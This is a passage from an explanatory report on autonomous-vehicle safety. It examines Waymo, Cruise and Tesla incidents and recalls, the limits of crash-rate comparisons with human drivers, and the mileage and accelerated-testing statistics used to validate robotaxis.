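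In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the 2025 update had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That suggests later improvements may have worked, although a car can break the law without receiving a citation.

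### Driving on into water and roadworks

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and kept driving. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* reports that the water swept the car into a creek. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because any of them might slow for such water on faster roads without stopping.

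The car detected the water, but its software may have misjudged the depth, since cameras and lidar detect mainly the surface. Or it may have given too little weight to the danger of going in, compared with the danger of stopping on a fast road. It is unclear from the filing whether the fault was in perception or planning, or whether the response was written or learned.

Slowing down is a reasonable compromise in front of a puddle, and the car's software may well have treated the flood as a large puddle. But a robotaxi should never test the depth of floodwater by driving in slowly, because by the time it finds out how deep the water is, it may be unable to back out.

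Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the accident, was to restrict where and when its cars could drive, using weather conditions and changes to their maps. It did not change how the driving software responded to water. Three weeks later, NHTSA recorded that the permanent remedy was still under development and asked for an amended report.

Such a restriction is a form of robust control, because it avoids every road that might be flooded without finding out which ones are. It can start within hours and needs no new training data, but it works only if somebody can predict where the water will be. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets. This suggests that the April limits did not cover every case.

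Problems with freeway roadworks were harder to fix. The table combines Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later dates from The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet responds to closures |
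| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software and began to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, California | California banned driverless freeway operation on 11 November |
| 6 November | One car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco | Part of the same ban |

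Waymo said that in the May events the cars had put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, had not recognised the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is a perception problem, but a car that recognises it and enters anyway to avoid something else has ranked two dangers wrongly, as a planner can when its rules conflict. Waymo does not say how many of the seven cars had each problem, or whether engineers set the ranking or the software learned it in training.

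The June update addressed both. It improved recognition, raised the priority of construction zones, and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. The last change is useful because a car doesn't have to be certain it is in a construction zone before it slows down. Waymo also arranged to identify planned closures in advance and to enable remote staff to help more.

After the November incidents, the California Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and noted that earlier corrections had not prevented them. Waymo stopped freeway service in its other cities too. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes on 19 November, with the permanent remedy still unfinished. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi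 Fleet*, a car-enthusiast site's summary of the filing, reports eight such events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

Retraining or reprogramming between releases can improve a fleet's handling of roadworks without solving the general problem, because one cone layout gives limited information about the next. No public document shows how the November closures differed from those the June update was supposed to handle, so it isn't clear whether the fix was too narrow or failed in cases it should have covered.

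The other recall of 19 November concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In the collision that prompted it, a Waymo car was following an officer's directions, which according to AutoSpies were to stop, when crossing traffic blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November.

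A stop signal remains in force when the driver can no longer see the person who gave it. A planner needs some memory of the signal to follow this convention, whether its behaviour is written or learned. The public accounts do not show whether Waymo's perception system lost track of the officer or its planner failed to act on a signal that the system still had stored.

### When the fallback goes wrong

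On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation before crossing. So many requests arrived at once that replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

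This can happen quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 people each answer a request every 30 seconds, or 100 a minute in total. At 40 requests a minute, no car waits long. If a blackout raises the number to 150 a minute, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After ten minutes, 500 cars are waiting, and a new request waits five minutes for an answer. The same thing happens with other numbers whenever requests arrive faster than people can answer them.

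Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution. Of the cases here, this one points most clearly to a procedure that people wrote. The procedure made sense for one car at one broken light, but it failed because every car needed help for the same reason. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also took down mobile networks, so some cars may have had trouble reaching anyone. The article also raises the possibility that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake or during a fire.

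During the outage, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company later gave its cars more information about regional power cuts. This should reduce the need for a car to treat each dark traffic light as a separate problem.

Two years before the Waymo incident, a Cruise robotaxi in the same city made the mistake of moving after a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres.

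In its recall filing that November, Cruise said the software had classified the crash as a side impact. The software's response to a side impact was to leave the traffic lane, which is usually good practice because a stopped car can cause another crash. The public evidence therefore shows a perception error followed by a response meant for a different kind of crash. It is less clear whether a learned component made the classification. Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers found that the car's sensors had briefly detected the woman's legs, but that the software did not keep tracking her. Cruise's remedy was to keep the car still after such a crash.

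Each company had prepared a fallback that suited most of the abnormal events its engineers had in mind. A person standing beside either car would probably have known at once what to do, but the car relied only on its own classification of the event. Cruise's design included no check for a person under the car before it moved.

### Evidence on Tesla

Tesla would be the most interesting comparison, because it says a single network turns camera images into driving commands. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025. By January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. NHTSA had contacted the company about videos of its robotaxis braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road.

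The news site Electrek estimated that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles by then, which is one crash per 57,000 miles. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* compares this with one crash per 98,000 miles for Waymo and, by Tesla's own figures, one minor crash per 229,000 miles for the average American driver.

Fourteen crashes are too few to give a precise rate. The true rate could reasonably be anywhere from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, so chance alone might explain the gap with Waymo. The comparison with human drivers is also doubtful because the robotaxi reports include very minor events, such as a crash with a bus while the Tesla was stationary, and people may not report those at the same rate. However, during this period a Tesla employee rode on board as a safety monitor and may have prevented some crashes.

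The reports are even less informative about unfamiliar situations. Two of the five newest crashes involved a car reversing into a pole or a tree, which are ordinary obstacles. Tesla removes the written description of each crash from the public version, calling it confidential business information, so outsiders cannot tell what the car encountered or whether its network or a safety check failed.

In October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as supporting evidence but contains no finding. If the claim is true, the network may have copied speeding from human drivers, as some imitation planners have done in simulation, but the petition does not show that it did.

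Because Waymo has driven far more miles and published far more about its failures, its long list of recalls is not evidence that mixed systems fail more often than fully learned ones.

### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's main defence is that human drivers would do worse, an argument it has made about a single crash and about its whole fleet.

On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV into the street near a school in Santa Monica, California. A Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. In a statement quoted by Blad, Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

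The fast reaction is a real advantage, but the model compares drivers "in this same situation", which takes the car's speed as given. With the same steady braking over the same distance, a car going 15.9 mph instead of 17 would have stopped before reaching her, because $\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9$. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars might have been going that slowly. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are supposed to behave near schools, including their speed.

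Waymo claimed in late 2025 that its fleet had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025). A year later, it claimed reductions of 95% for serious crashes and 82% for crashes causing any injury (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

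Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind such figures in a peer-reviewed article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They divided the number of crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA for cars with nobody at the wheel by the distance those cars had driven. They based the human rate on police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas. They then adjusted that rate to account for injuries missing from police records and because Waymo's cars spend more time in busy parts of town than most drivers do.

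The researchers work for Waymo. NPR points to supporting analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, but the two may not be independent, since the newsletter's author also writes for Ars Technica. Insurance claims are a better check because they do not depend on what police record. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million miles. The cars had two injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 26.

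These reductions are so large that plausible errors in the adjustments are unlikely to remove them. But the comparison is with the average for all human drivers, including those who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. A sober, attentive driver is a harder standard. Waymo also chooses the conditions it drives in. When it keeps its cars off roads that may flood, its record excludes those miles, while human drivers in the same city still drive some of them. Avoiding those roads does improve safety, but Waymo's average then doesn't show how its cars would handle a flood.

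Crash rates also omit dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. None of the school-bus violations in the December 2025 recall involved a collision, so they didn't affect Waymo's crash rate. The number of crashes in a city can also rise while the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, even though its crash rate per million miles is falling.

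A fleet's average crash rate can hide a rare flaw. As an invented example, suppose that human drivers have 400 injury crashes per 100 million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 80, a reduction of 80%. Now add a flaw that causes an injury crash every time a car meets a flooded fast road, which happens once every 10 million miles. The fleet's total rises to 90 and the reduction is still 77.5%, even though the cars fail every time they meet that situation.

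### How many miles would be enough?

Deaths are rarer still. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to travel to match them. If deaths occur independently at a rate $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of none in $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$. To show at 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, that chance must be at most 5% at the human rate:

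$$e^{-\lambda m} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take much longer, because it requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

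Dagens reports that Waymo had driven more than 127 million driverless miles by the start of 2026. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about 1.4 deaths would be expected over that distance, and there would be none about a quarter of the time by chance. Even a record of no deaths would therefore not have shown that Waymo's fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. Injury crashes are much more common, so Waymo can already make strong claims about them.

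The formula also assumes that the fleet's death rate stays the same, but a software change can alter it. The school-bus fault came with a release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September 2025 and finished correcting in mid-November. At about 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles in between. At the human death rate, there would be no deaths over that distance 82% of the time, so the absence of deaths during one release is almost no evidence about its death rate. The roughly 100 million miles before that release were driven by software that did not have this fault.

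Those older miles still have some value because most of the software carries over from one release to the next, but how much they should count is a matter of judgement. When Waymo changed one method of prediction, an unrelated feature that had worked for a long time began to send cars past school buses.

Correlated mistakes cause another difficulty. When seven cars drive into the same kind of roadworks on one day, their errors provide much less information than seven unrelated ones would. A fleet could drive a very long way without a death and then have several in one night, after a storm or a faulty update.

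### Making rare events common

Accelerated testing tries to get the same information from far fewer miles. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations more often than real drivers do, and then corrected for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a traffic scene $x$ in normal driving, $q(x)$ its probability in the test, and $C(x)$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, then

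$$\text{crash rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[C(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

Suppose another driver makes a very tight cut-in on 1 drive in 10,000, and the test raises this to 1 in 10. In 1,000 test drives, the car meets 100 tight cut-ins and crashes in five of them. Because the test made tight cut-ins a thousand times more common, each crash counts as one thousandth of a crash. The estimate is therefore $5 \times 0.001 / 1{,}000$, or one crash in 200,000 drives. Ordinary driving would need about a million drives to produce the same five crashes.

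The hard part is choosing which vehicle should do what, and when, because most random aggression leads to nothing or to crashes that would never happen in practice. Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make these choices. They trained only on safety-critical moments, cutting the uneventful stretches and joining up the rest, much as Gigaflow discards experience that its critic already predicts well. They report that the method speeds up testing by between 1,000 and 100,000 times. They also used it with a real car on test tracks, where the car's software received the positions of simulated vehicles and had to respond to them.

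The correction is accurate only if $p$ is accurate. If tight cut-ins actually happen on 1 drive in 1,000, the estimate above is ten times too low, and extra testing will not reveal the error. These probabilities come from models fitted to recorded traffic, and those models are least accurate for the rarest behaviour. The test must also give some probability to every kind of crash that can occur on the road, because a scene that the simulator cannot produce adds nothing to the estimate.

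Feng and colleagues tested how a car copes with other vehicles in ordinary traffic. Many fatal crashes happen there, so a thousandfold reduction in the testing needed is valuable. Their tests would not have revealed Waymo's problems with deep water or an officer hidden by crossing traffic. To find the school-bus fault, testers would have had to simulate a stopped bus and keep the car waiting beside it until the new prediction method classified the car as an obstruction.
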